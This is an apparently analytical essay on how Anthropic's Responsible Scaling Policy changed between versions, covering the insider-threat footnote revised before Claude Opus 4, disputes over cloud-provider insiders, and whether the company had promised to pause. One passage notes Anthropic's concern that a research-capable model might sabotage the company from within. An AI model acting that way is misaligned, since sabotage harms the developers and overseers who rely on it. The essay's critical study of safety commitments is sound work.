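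About seven weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Garrison Lovely reported in Obsolete that the company had broken its original promise because its policy did not publicly define ASL-4. A spokesperson first told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, although the March 2025 revision was the one that withdrew the commitment. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define the ASL-4 thresholds. Lovely included this reply and clarified that the company had disclosed the change in a redline linked from its list of versions, though not on the page itself. Anthropic lists no redline for version 2.1, so he probably found the one for version 2.2, which repeated the earlier notes.

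Anthropic was right about the thresholds, since Version 2.1 described the abilities that would require ASL-4 safeguards. An employee wrote online that the company had tested Claude Opus 4 against these thresholds and published the results, but wrongly listed AI R&D-4 as one of them. The policy required only ASL-3 security for AI R&D-4 and reserved ASL-4 for AI R&D-5. The employee confused the two while correcting a journalist, which suggests that outsiders had little chance of checking the claim.

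Lovely was right that the policy still lacked the warning-sign evaluations. Anthropic had run tests, but it had originally promised to choose them before training, when nobody yet knew how the model would score. The ASL-4 safeguards also remained undefined. Anthropic did not violate the policy then in force, because it had formally withdrawn the promise before the release. But it had replaced a commitment that had a deadline with one that was easier to meet, shortly before the deadline would have mattered, and the public notice was easy to miss.

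### Weaker, vaguer or better specified

A change can belong in more than one of these groups. The new security standard, for instance, is clearer about which attackers it covers and covers fewer of them.

| Subject | Version 1.0 | Versions 2.0 and 2.1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Early signs require ASL-3 | Similar abilities prompt more tests and preparation | Weaker |
| Cyberattacks | Part of the misuse threshold | Under investigation, with no threshold | Weaker |
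| Testing interval | Three months | Six months | Weaker |
| Safety margin | Sixfold | Informal forecasts | Weaker and vaguer |
| Proof of danger | Pass marks, for autonomy only | Written case, with the burden of proof on Anthropic | Vaguer, but stricter when results are unclear |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Many listed measures | Results to demonstrate | Vaguer |
| Theft by states | Must be expensive | Out of scope if the state targets Anthropic | Better specified and weaker |
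| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | General increase in risk | Defined users, time limit and 2023 baseline | Better specified |
| AI research | A guess about ASL-4 | Two defined thresholds by version 2.1 | Better specified |
| The next level up | Definition and warning tests before training | Thresholds defined, no promised warning tests | Weaker |

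## Whether the security requirement was relaxed to fit the release of Claude Opus 4

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, and eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it had put under ASL-3 safeguards. The revision changed one footnote. Until then, the ASL-3 Security Standard had required Anthropic to protect its model weights against theft by most of its own employees. Under the new footnote, the standard no longer required protection against theft by any employee who could access the systems that handle the weights.

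Ryan Greenblatt objected to the change the day after the release. He welcomed the new safeguards, but wrote that a company should not quietly weaken a requirement at the last minute in order to meet it. He thought the new requirement was too weak for the models it would eventually have to cover. He also suspected that Anthropic had been violating the old requirement shortly before changing it.

### What Anthropic built

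After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet earlier that year, Anthropic decided to give its next top model ASL-3 safeguards even if tests did not show that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the safeguards running before they became necessary. Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic therefore applied the safeguards as a precaution and kept the option of returning to weaker ones.

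Anthropic judged that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not come close to the threshold. Greenblatt doubted that anyone could be sure of this, given how poorly researchers understood the risk. But he thought the best models from OpenAI and Google were about as likely as Opus 4 to have crossed the line, and that those companies had much worse safeguards.

Experts on biological weapons had told Anthropic that making one takes a long time, so an attacker would need a model's help repeatedly. The deployment safeguards therefore concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which reliably get past a model's defences on more than one question. The filters and slower monitoring that Anthropic had planned in 2024 were now running, though the filters at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic rewards outsiders for reporting jailbreaks and aims to strengthen the filters against a new one within days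 or weeks.

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Employees need a colleague's approval to access the model weights, as Anthropic had planned, and their access expires automatically. Staff computers block unapproved software, and changes to sensitive code need extra review. The limits on outgoing data were still "preliminary". Companies that host Claude must have equivalent controls, including their own protections against insider threats.

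Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks. This was just inside the range it had expected to need and below the share it had reported a year earlier, although it may not have counted the same jobs both times. It also admitted that it still had to reduce the number of exceptions to its controls and ways to bypass them.

The dispute was about whether this large programme of work would have met the standard that applied until 13 May. Neither Greenblatt nor anyone else involved claimed that Anthropic had made the work up.

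### Who counts as a sophisticated insider

In version 1.0, Anthropic promised that attackers without state backing would be unlikely to succeed in stealing an ASL-3 model. That version did not define insiders or exclude any of them. In version 2.0, Anthropic listed its own employees among the attackers it had to withstand, except for highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. In version 2.2, it kept employees on the list but rewrote the footnote to that entry.

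| Version | What Anthropic promised | Which insiders it left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | A programme against insider threats, with controls that need more than one person and a security team that tests for such threats | None |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | Controls against "most insider risk" | Highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state |
| 2.2 | Controls against "basic insider risk", from people with no access to systems that process model weights | Anyone who has such access or can request it for a limited time, and every insider compromised by a state |

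The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition depends on access, not skill. It covers a new engineer who is allowed to request an hour on the right system, but not a skilled hacker in the sales department, who counts as a basic insider. The exclusion therefore left out the employees with the best opportunity to steal the weights.

The change did not remove any safeguard. The rule that a second person must approve access applies to exactly the employees whom Anthropic excluded from the requirement, and when Anthropic announced the ASL-3 safeguards, it said it would keep improving its defences against "more sophisticated insider threats". But it no longer had to show that these defences were good enough.

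How much the change removed from the requirement depends on how many people have this kind of access. Anthropic gave no number in the policy or in its notes on the change, and its public list of revisions still has none. Anthropic also didn't explain what it means for a system to "process" weights. Greenblatt guessed that the phrase covers every way of working with a model except through a locked-down interface. If so, a large share of the technical staff might have this access.

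He saw two further problems. An outsider who takes over an employee's account gains that employee's access, so he doubted that a company could be highly protected against organised criminals without also being protected against its staff. Employees can also judge their company's security most easily by asking themselves whether they could steal the weights. If the policy accepts that they could, they have less reason to complain when they find that they can.

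In the discussion of Greenblatt's post, someone asked why a company that cares about safety would resist guarding against people who need access for their work. Greenblatt replied that good security is difficult and can slow research down. One participant said it might involve, for example, having a randomly chosen colleague inspect the code and commands whenever a researcher did anything unusual with the weights, and keeping the offices and data centres disconnected from the internet. The old wording did not demand these particular steps, but complying with a strict reading of it could have taken Anthropic a good deal of time.

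### How much theft matters

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that neither of the dangers that call for ASL-3 security depends much on theft by insiders. The risk of amateurs building weapons rises mainly if many people get an unfiltered model, and a universal jailbreak is more likely to give them one than a theft is. Relatively few employees might be able to steal the weights, so Anthropic thought they did not change the risk much. At the AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerns a model that can do a junior researcher's whole job, Anthropic worried mostly that the model itself would sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require anyone to steal it.

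Greenblatt thought one could reasonably argue that ASL-3 security, even in its new form, was good enough for the CBRN-3 weapons threshold. But he worried that people might steal a model for its commercial value, after which copies could spread widely. Those copies would also become more dangerous as people learned to get more out of models.

He rejected the argument about AI research. A model that can replace a junior researcher is fast and cheap, and he guessed that it might make AI research about 1.5 times as fast. A hostile or careless developer who stole it would speed up too.

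Greenblatt's main objection was that ASL-3 security has to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold, not just for the first model that needs it. For AI research, the next threshold was AI R&D-5, which required two years' worth of progress in one year. He estimated that Anthropic might not have to strengthen its security until AI research was about five times as fast, and that it might notice the acceleration late. Until then, it could keep models far more powerful than Opus 4 under a standard that did not cover employees with access to them. He thought AI R&D-4 should trigger ASL-4 security instead.

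He expected the objection that someone less careful would build or give away such models anyway. He answered that the policy was supposed to describe what would keep risk acceptable if every developer followed something similar, so the carelessness of others did not justify weak requirements. He added that other companies had made weaker security commitments than Anthropic.

Anthropic's argument is stronger for Opus 4, which it placed under ASL-3 because of weapons risks, than for AI research. Even for Opus 4, the argument depends on there being few potential thieves, which outsiders cannot check. Its reasoning about AI research is hard to follow, because the ASL-3 Security Standard was the one fixed safeguard it required at AI R&D-4, alongside a written case about misaligned goals. The requirement has little purpose if theft hardly matters at that level, and if theft does matter, it is odd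 to leave out the people best placed to commit it. Anthropic could answer that outside thieves are the bigger threat and that it would have tightened the standard in time.

Anthropic never said that any of its models fell into the gap Greenblatt described. In February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below AI R&D-4, and two weeks later it replaced the whole scheme with version 3.0.

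### Was Anthropic briefly in breach?

The security standard applied to storing a model as well as selling it. It took effect once Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had reached a threshold, which may have happened before 14 May, while the old footnote was still in force. Greenblatt reasoned that Anthropic would have had little reason to change the standard if the safeguards it had ready at that point had met the old one. He did not claim to have proved a breach, and he listed several ways Anthropic could have complied throughout.

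Anthropic may have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up. The policy allowed the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve quicker substitutes that gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. Greenblatt suggested that Anthropic could also have deleted every copy of the weights outside secure storage until the new version of the policy took effect. In that case Anthropic broke no rule, but it lowered a standard it could meet for a while.

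Or a late security assessment may have found a gap, which Anthropic then covered with temporary measures until it changed the text. Greenblatt thought it would be bad for compliance to depend on a last-minute check. Anthropic disclosed that earlier outside audits of its ASL-3 design had produced "important suggestions" for improving it. It did not give their dates or say whether they concerned insiders, so the disclosure is only slight support for this explanation.

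Anthropic may also have made its formal decision about Opus 4's abilities after the change, which would mean no more than eight days before the release. Greenblatt hoped it had not, because delaying tests until the requirement was weaker would be especially bad. A late decision could have a more innocent explanation, since Anthropic had already planned to use ASL-3 safeguards and so had less reason to hurry. But it also had to check the model against the ASL-4 thresholds and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before the release, which would have been a lot to do in eight days.

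Anthropic's leaders may have believed that the company met the old standard all along, if they sided with the staff who thought that sophisticated insiders were out of scope. Greenblatt did not list this possibility, but the disagreement among staff that Karnofsky later described suggests it. A promise to deal with "most insider risk" is vague enough to allow that reading. Anthropic had said that where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, it would follow the judgment of the officer or the chief executive and try to clarify the point in the next update. Version 2.2 could have been such a clarification, although Anthropic did not call it one. It wrote that the update "excludes" these insiders and that only a narrower group had been "explicitly" excluded before.

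Finally, the safeguards may simply have fallen short of the old standard for a few days or weeks.

| What may have happened | Did Anthropic comply? | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Costly temporary measures met the old standard | Yes | The plan for those measures, which the board and the trust should have received |
| A late assessment found a gap, and temporary measures covered it | Yes | The date and findings of the assessment, and the plan for the measures |
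| The decision about Opus 4's abilities came after the change | Yes, on paper | The date of the decision |
| Anthropic had always read the old standard leniently | Only if that reading was reasonable | Internal guidance on the standard from before May 2025 |
| The safeguards fell short for a time | No | A report of non-compliance, or an assessment of the safeguards against the old text |

Most of these records should exist if Anthropic followed its own procedures. Its policy required the two executives to base their decision on two written reports, one about the model's abilities and one about its safeguards. Anthropic had also promised to notify the American government when a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, so the date of that notice would help date the decision. Anthropic could probably settle most of the question by publishing a few dates, without revealing anything useful to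 a thief.

The only public evidence on this point is Anthropic's list of revisions, where the company admits four lapses from the policy's first year but mentions no breach in May 2025. This is weak evidence that there was no breach, because the list contains no later review like the one that covered those lapses.

The lenient reading has the best support because it fits what Karnofsky later wrote about staff disagreement, while the other possibilities are inferred from the timing. But his account is also somewhat unfavorable to Anthropic, because he thought the company could not realistically have met the requirement in time under the strict reading. If that reading was correct, only temporary measures or a late decision could have kept Anthropic in compliance.

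The approaching release is the most likely reason Anthropic changed the footnote when it did, since the ASL-3 standard was about to apply to a model for the first time. In that sense, the company did fit the requirement to the release. Anthropic may still have been right that the old requirement was stricter than Opus 4 needed.

Greenblatt thought the immediate stakes were modest. He guessed that the models of May 2025 would cause around 50,000 expected deaths a year if they had no safeguards, a figure that averages over many possible outcomes, including unlikely disasters. He did not regard the risk as a threat to humanity's survival, and wrote that temporarily weaker security for Opus 4 did not seem like "that big of a deal". He also noted that the CBRN-3 threshold was deliberately cautious. He was worried that outsiders could not tell what had happened, and that they would be no better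 informed when the models were far more dangerous.

### Do cloud providers' employees count as insiders?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Claude in their data centres, so the model's weights are not only on Anthropic's own machines. In late 2025 Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that this put the company in breach of version 2.2 of the policy. Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, and he saw no exception for teams at the companies that host the weights. He argued that such a team, with approval from a senior executive, would have physical access to the machines and could probably obtain the weights.

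He relied partly on a white paper in which Anthropic described the measures a data centre would need to keep a model secret from the people who run the centre. Most of these measures were not standard practice, and he took the paper as a sign that Anthropic's own providers did not have them all.

Habryka thought a theft was unlikely. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk in the next year. A critic thought even 6% was absurdly high, because executives would be risking prison and their company's reputation. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers had taken a similar risk when they cheated on emissions tests. His concern was whether the policy meant "anything at all". He did not consider Anthropic's arrangements especially reckless, and was not even sure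 that he wanted the company to have good security.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied publicly that ASL-3 protections covered every place where the company ran its models, including the cloud, and that it had made no exceptions. He wrote that he would agree Anthropic was in violation if it had made any. He could not discuss particular partners. Habryka then asked him by email whether this meant that the cloud providers could not extract the weights even with an executive's support. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 revision, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

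Karnofsky also told Habryka that the threat he described was out of scope because of that revision. This argument requires that a cloud provider's staff can count as "insiders" of Anthropic. Karnofsky thought they could, and found a definition by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, that seemed to support him. He argued that it made sense to group everyone with authorised access, whoever employs them, because they are all hard to defend against and the company has its own reasons to keep the group small.

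Habryka had asked between five and fifteen people, many of whom knew something about cybersecurity, and reported that none of them read the exclusion as broadly as Karnofsky did. They thought it covered perhaps 50 to 100 people, whereas Habryka thought Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000. Another participant checked how RAND used the word "insider" in its report on protecting model weights. One passage gave company employees as an example of insiders, which suggests that there are others, but almost everywhere else RAND mentioned only employees.

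Habryka's reading fits the text better. Anthropic attached the footnote about insiders to the words "internal employees". It dealt with partners separately, in a requirement to document how models in a partner's data centre would meet the same criteria. Anthropic also required its partners to have insider-threat protections, but that requirement more naturally refers to each partner's own insiders.

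Karnofsky then changed his argument. He wrote that he had been thinking of sophisticated insiders as people with authorised access to the weights, and that even after asking around he did not know why the policy referred instead to access to "systems that process model weights". On his reading, people at a cloud provider who could reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights were in scope after all. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners.

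This differs from his first defence, because Anthropic has to show that it can stop the provider's staff only if they are in scope. If they are, the public has only the word of two employees that it can. Habryka still believed that the company was in breach, because he thought many people at the providers had physical access without authorisation. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer text in the next version, and took the episode as a sign that the policy had become too detailed. It is at least as strong a sign that Anthropic had not settled what those details meant, since someone working on the policy could not find out why a key definition was worded as it was.

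### Had anyone shown that the controls were too weak?

Dave Kasten had challenged Habryka's argument in an exchange before the long post appeared. Habryka had written that the cloud providers "almost certainly" did not meet the ASL-3 standard, and Kasten asked how he knew. Many organisations run sensitive work on machines they do not fully control, using a mixture of technical and other controls to limit the risk. Some of the providers also host classified work for the American government. Kasten said he would readily change his mind if Habryka identified an inadequate control, but he thought Habryka had not tried to.

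Habryka replied that his complaint was that Anthropic had promised something it was not doing, not that its defences were weak. He offered a bet at two to one on what an independent expert would conclude. He also said that one or two Anthropic employees he had asked did not seem to think the company could withstand a senior insider at a provider, though he admitted that they were not up to date on the subject.

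This doesn't fully answer the objection, because whether Anthropic kept its promise depends on how strong the defences are. A commenter under the later post wrote, more specifically, that Amazon designs its machines so that none of its staff can access a customer's data, and that a security firm had reviewed the design and found no gaps. Habryka doubted that the design would hold up against someone with unlimited physical access, and pointed again to Anthropic's white paper.

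Kasten is right that nobody has demonstrated a failure. But Anthropic's own policy required it to document how its models would meet the standard in partners' data centres, so it was not up to critics to prove a failure. The company may have good reasons to keep that document private, but outsiders who haven't seen it can't confirm or rule out the breach.

These definitions matter somewhat less under version 3.4, because Anthropic's promise on weapons is now to keep the protections it already has. The company recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders with the highest levels of access, but only once models can automate research. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for signs of trouble, including suspicious behaviour by staff.

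### Two incidents in 2026

Contractors misused their position in 2026 but did not steal any weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few people at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, then used the models for purposes outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block biological questions. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April and cut off their access within 90 minutes.

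The incident supports part of each side's argument. The contractors got an unfiltered model without stealing it, which fits Anthropic's view that theft is not the main route to misuse. But they worked for outside companies, and the access had been open for several weeks before the tip, so Habryka had reason to want a clear rule about partners' staff.

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion into its business systems, which did not reach any model weights. The ASL-3 Security Standard protects weights, so the intrusion does not show that Anthropic failed to meet it. Nor is the intrusion much evidence that the weights are safe, because the systems that hold them have separate controls, which the intruders may not have tried to get past.

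## Whether Anthropic had promised to pause

In the early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised more than once to stop training more powerful models if it missed a safety requirement. The promise was nearly unconditional in 2023. In October 2024 Anthropic added an exception in case competitors were reckless, and since February 2026 it has promised to delay in only two situations.

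### The promise of 2023

In version 1.0, Anthropic promised in bold type to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. It defined scaling as making models more capable, whether with more computing power or better algorithms.

One reader worried that the words "and/or" let Anthropic hold back a release while building stronger models internally. The detailed procedure was stricter and required Anthropic to stop training if a test showed that a model was nearing the next level before that level's security measures were ready. Missing deployment safeguards delayed only the use of the model, including use by Anthropic's own staff.

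If the model really was close to the next level, training could not resume until Anthropic had defined that level, amended the policy and put the security measures in place. If the model had already passed it, the company would lock down the weights immediately, and a group including the chief executive would consider deleting them. The board had to approve any amendment. A pause could therefore end either because the company finished its safeguards or because the board agreed to change the tests or the policy.

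Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause during which its partners kept the models they already had. It would have had little reason to write that if it had not meant the pause literally. Anthropic dropped the promise from version 2.0 without mentioning the removal in its notes on that version. The nearest replacements are procedures for pausing and a promise to prepare "internal stakeholders" for the possibility.

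Version 1.0 made one exception, for an "extreme emergency" in which Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions. Its example was a rogue state whose reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI would help prevent. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. Otherwise it expected most changes to be "incremental", such as adding a level or adjusting a test.

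A reader could fairly conclude that ordinary competition was no reason to drop the pause. A footnote on how to measure a model's danger supports that conclusion. In it, Anthropic said it would not count rivals' language models as part of the existing risk, because one company's dangerous model does not make another's acceptable.

Anthropic described the policy in the same way to the British government. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* says the company was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and calls the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part. Anthropic hoped other developers would adopt similar policies, but did not make its own promise depend on their doing so.

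### The competitor clause of 2024

In versions 2.0 and 2.1, Anthropic still called the policy a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". If a model needed ASL-3 security that Anthropic did not have, the company would not train any equally or more capable model until that security was in place. It could keep the existing model in use in the meantime with temporary measures. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards were good enough, and had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

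The exception changed more than the procedure did. Anthropic removed the passage about an extreme emergency and added the footnote that let it lower its safeguards if a less careful rival seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the danger. A year earlier, it had refused to excuse its own models by pointing to rivals' models, at least when measuring danger.

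The new exception was also easier to use. It did not require a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe, and Anthropic no longer had to consult governments first, though it would have to admit the risk and press the American government to act. Anthropic did not include this among the notable changes in the version 2.0 changelog.

Karnofsky wrote in his essay on version 3.0 that the policy had always contained language warning that Anthropic might revise away key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is true from October 2024 onward, but it is a stretch for version 1.0. Under that version, a truly reckless company might have counted as a "clearly bad actor", but a competitor with a weaker policy would not have.

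### What remains in version 3.0

When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it said it could not unilaterally commit to following its recommendations for the industry. It described the old policy as a commitment made "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This description omits the footnote about competitors, but it is the company's own account of what it had promised, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the promise had always depended on rivals.

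Anthropic amended the policy instead of invoking the competitor clause, so it never had to make the admissions that the clause required. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, had "not yet arisen".

The remaining pause provision is in an appendix to version 3.0. It applies to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

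If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. But the obligation also ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a careless rival could end the pause by catching up, even if Anthropic's model is no safer.

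Anthropic has also promised to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level can make a strong case for safety. It would then wait until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs. This promise does not apply if even one of those competitors cannot make such a case. Anthropic has separately committed to make a serious effort to match better safeguards that a rival has adopted at reasonable cost, but this does not necessarily involve any delay.

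Neither promise to delay applies when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless, which is close to the situation Anthropic said it was preparing for. The company also warned that it would often lack the information to tell whether a promise applied. Karnofsky, who led the drafting, points out that it is very hard for a company to find out how well its rivals protect their models or how capable their unreleased models are. He describes the appendix as an attempt to signal intentions, not a real solution to the race, and thinks its benefits and drawbacks are both small.

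Anthropic kept an appendix on competitors in version 3.4. It can still choose to pause in other circumstances, but since February 2026 it has not promised to.

| Version | What would trigger a pause | Who could end it | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | A model nears the next level before the security for that level is ready | The company, by finishing the safeguards, or the board, by approving new tests or a new policy | An extreme emergency, in consultation with governments |
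| 2.0 to 2.2 | A model needs ASL-3 security that Anthropic does not have | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, by accepting the safeguards, or the board, by amending the policy | A rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangers the world |
| 3.0 | A highly capable model, if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its close competitors are careful | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, when they judge that the risk is contained, the lead is gone or Anthropic has matched its rivals, or the board, by amending the policy | None needed, because most situations are outside the promise |

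### What employees said

The best-known defence of the pause commitment comes from an argument on LessWrong in October 2023. A critic wrote that the policy did not make clear "under what conditions it would actually pause", for how long, or what would allow Anthropic to continue. Evan Hubinger replied that the critic had evidently not read the policy. He quoted the bold sentence, called the conditions "very clear" and complained of "exceedingly lazy takes". Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another Anthropic employee, marked his agreement. But Hubinger added that the policy's safeguards were not enough to prevent an existential catastrophe.

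Habryka then argued that nothing in the policy would make Anthropic stop. He wrote that the ASL-3 security measures were a checklist the company could complete whenever it liked. Hubinger answered that if Anthropic had a sufficiently capable model before it finished the checklist, it had to pause training. He conceded that this was a "relatively weak commitment" to pause, and that Anthropic had not yet written any non-security conditions for stopping training.

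Later events support Hubinger on this point. Karnofsky came to think that Anthropic could not realistically reach ASL-3 security in the time available if it had to cover insiders with access to the weights, and Habryka himself called the security people expected of ASL-4 unachievable. Security could therefore have forced a pause. Anthropic avoided that possibility by changing the requirements, first for insiders and then for the higher levels. Another participant in the 2023 discussions predicted the outcome better than either of them, writing that Anthropic would take the precautions it thought sensible and "pause when they think it's a good idea".

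After version 3.0 came out, Habryka cited Hubinger's old comment as typical of how employees had treated doubters. Hubinger said he had been responding to the critic's claim that the lines were unclear. He said he had shown where they were, but had not promised that Anthropic would never move them. Habryka replied that the critic had asked when Anthropic would "actually" pause, and that any answer had to consider the chance that the company would rewrite the policy. He thought an honest answer in 2023 would have been that Anthropic intended to follow these guidelines for now, depending heavily on what its rivals did, and was promising only to announce any changes and follow its procedure for making them.

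Drake Thomas also considers the quotation a weak example of employees using the policy to dismiss critics, and Hubinger's description of the text was accurate. But in the same exchange, Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic "has already committed to a scaling pause under certain circumstances", which describes the company's future conduct as well as its document. He had also published an essay called *RSPs are pauses done right*, in which he complained that calls for a pause were nebulous and offered such policies as a concrete first step. He made clear that the plan depended on governments turning these policies into law, but few readers of that title would have expected the company to remove the pause before it ever applied.

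Habryka also cites his memory of private conversations. He says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic "to a mast", as Odysseus had himself bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. At most, he says, they added that the company would revise the policy as it learned what worked. He does not recall any of them saying that it applied only if other companies adopted similar policies.

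Nobody can check Habryka's memory of these conversations, but it matches version 1.0 and what Anthropic told the British government. It also fits Thomas's concession that the company conveyed a much firmer commitment than it kept. Thomas still works at Anthropic and was partly criticising himself, so his account deserves more weight than a critic's.

Some outsiders had already noticed the gap between the policy's presentation and its text. Well before version 3.0, Greenblatt reviewed *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* on LessWrong and credited the policy with helping to spread similar commitments to other companies. But he called its presentation "misleading in practice", at least to people in AI safety, because the policy did not strictly require a pause and he did not expect Anthropic to stop and wait for sufficient safeguards. Williams and Freund, by contrast,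 read the old policy as a commitment to pause, as would most people who took its central sentence at face value.

### What the designers intended

METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the general idea of such policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a week after Anthropic published version 1.0 of its own. It asked whether developers were prepared to pause if they could not improve their protections quickly. It also suggested that a company could commit to an indefinite pause for AI that might cause human extinction. METR credited Paul Christiano with much of the design and thanked Karnofsky for help with framing and language.

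METR also proposed an escape clause, because careful companies might otherwise slow down while careless ones raced ahead. A developer could continue if it believed that the risk from others was unacceptably high and if it had tried every other way to prevent that risk, including campaigning intensively for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

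These conditions are stricter than the ones Anthropic later adopted. Under version 2.0, the company did not have to try everything else first or declare that its own work had become unsafe, though it did have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models. Karnofsky now says he would tone down METR's language about unacceptable and immediate risk, because he no longer expects such clear evidence of danger.

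Karnofsky's claim that a voluntary pause was never a core goal led critics to search his earlier writing. In a 2023 essay, he had hoped for "wide consensus that pausing under certain conditions would be good". He replied that he had wanted this consensus to lead to regulation, and that if he had been hoping for voluntary pauses, he would have written that the policies made those more likely. The essay does connect the consensus to regulation, so his answer is convincing.

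Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) is harder to explain in this way. Under its definition, a company that makes an if-then commitment undertakes to delay deployment or development, if necessary, until the safeguards are ready. Karnofsky (2024) repeated the promise to delay in a second paper that December. One commenter thought it would be odd to read this as including an unstated "unless other groups are not also delaying".

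Karnofsky did raise the exception later in the first paper, suggesting that companies reserve the right to stop complying if a developer outside the scheme was close to building more capable models. He also did not list a pause by one company among the potential benefits. He consistently hoped for regulation and expected commitments to have exceptions. But this doesn't show that companies had not promised to pause, since a company can say it will pause even when its aim is to bring about regulation.

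Another commenter guessed that Karnofsky never thought Anthropic should pause alone, but wanted the policy to promise it anyway because the promise would push people to do safety work. This is compatible with Karnofsky's account of his goals, since he wrote that the pressure did not depend on ironclad commitments. If the guess is right, it does little to defend Anthropic's honesty, because the public was relying on a promise that one of its designers did not want the company to keep in all circumstances.

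Karnofsky did not work at Anthropic when it adopted version 1.0, so his intentions are only indirect evidence of what the company meant. He thinks people now give different accounts of the change because they had different goals for the policy from the start. Even he has referred to the time when the original policy "implied a pause should happen".

### A promise, a condition or a plan

Much of the dispute comes from treating three kinds of statement as the same. A company can promise to pause but reserve the right to amend the promise. It can make a promise to pause that applies only if its rivals meet some condition. Or it can say that it currently intends to pause. If that statement was sincere, the company breaks no promise by later changing its mind.

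Version 1.0 was a promise that Anthropic had the right to amend but could suspend only in an extreme emergency. The company had told readers what sort of changes to expect, and removing the pause was not among them. Anthropic did not present version 1.0 as a statement of intention, though defenders treat it as one when they answer that the company could always revise the policy.

Versions 2.0 to 2.2 combined a conditional promise with the same right to amend. If Anthropic had waited for a reckless rival to cross a threshold, then lowered its safeguards and made the required admissions, it would have kept its promise. Karnofsky considered drafting a new policy and holding it back until the company had to use the escape clause. He thought this would not obviously have been wrong, but leaned against it. Anthropic amended the policy instead, which the rules allowed but which left the original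 promise unfulfilled.

In version 3.0, Anthropic openly states the conditions on its two promises to delay. Most of its other safety goals are statements of intention, and it says they are not "hard commitments". Anthropic is therefore more honest in the new version about how little it is promising, but this doesn't change what it promised in 2023.

### The bet on a pause

Habryka's argument with Hubinger led him to create a prediction market on whether the security commitments of October 2023 would make Anthropic pause for a month or more. Hubinger had suggested such a market, though he did not know whether the company would announce a pause if it made one. Traders put the chance at 21% at one point and at 11% later.

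A low market price does not show that Anthropic broke a promise, because a company that finishes its safeguards in time never has to pause. The market's terms are more revealing. Habryka points out that, although Hubinger helped settle them, they make no exception for a change in the policy. The market therefore resolves to "no" even if Anthropic avoids a pause by rewriting its commitments.

The two are supposed to agree on the result. At Hubinger's suggestion, they would not settle on "no" until Anthropic reached ASL-4, since it might pause at any time before then. Anthropic has since stopped using ASLs to define the safeguards for future models, so it may never announce that it has reached ASL-4.

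## Whether the 2026 policy holds Anthropic to anything

Version 3 drops the general promise to pause and relies mainly on public disclosure. Every few months Anthropic has to explain how dangerous it thinks its models are, and in some cases it has to let outsiders check the explanation. It also has to publish safety goals that it would be embarrassed to miss. By December 2026, after nine months under these rules, Anthropic had issued two Risk Reports, METR had reviewed parts of both, and the company had decided that it met its threshold for AI research.

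### What Anthropic has to publish

Version 3.4 opens with a table of four dangers. A model might help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, or it might replace the rare experts needed to design new ones. A model might also sabotage the work of an institution that relies on it heavily, in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. And AI might automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself. For each danger, the table lists Anthropic's own plan and what it thinks every leading developer should do.

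Anthropic now recommends that developers give "a strong argument" that their models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, where it previously recommended lists of controls. It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. It would like independent bodies to judge every developer's argument, but until such bodies exist, it judges its own.

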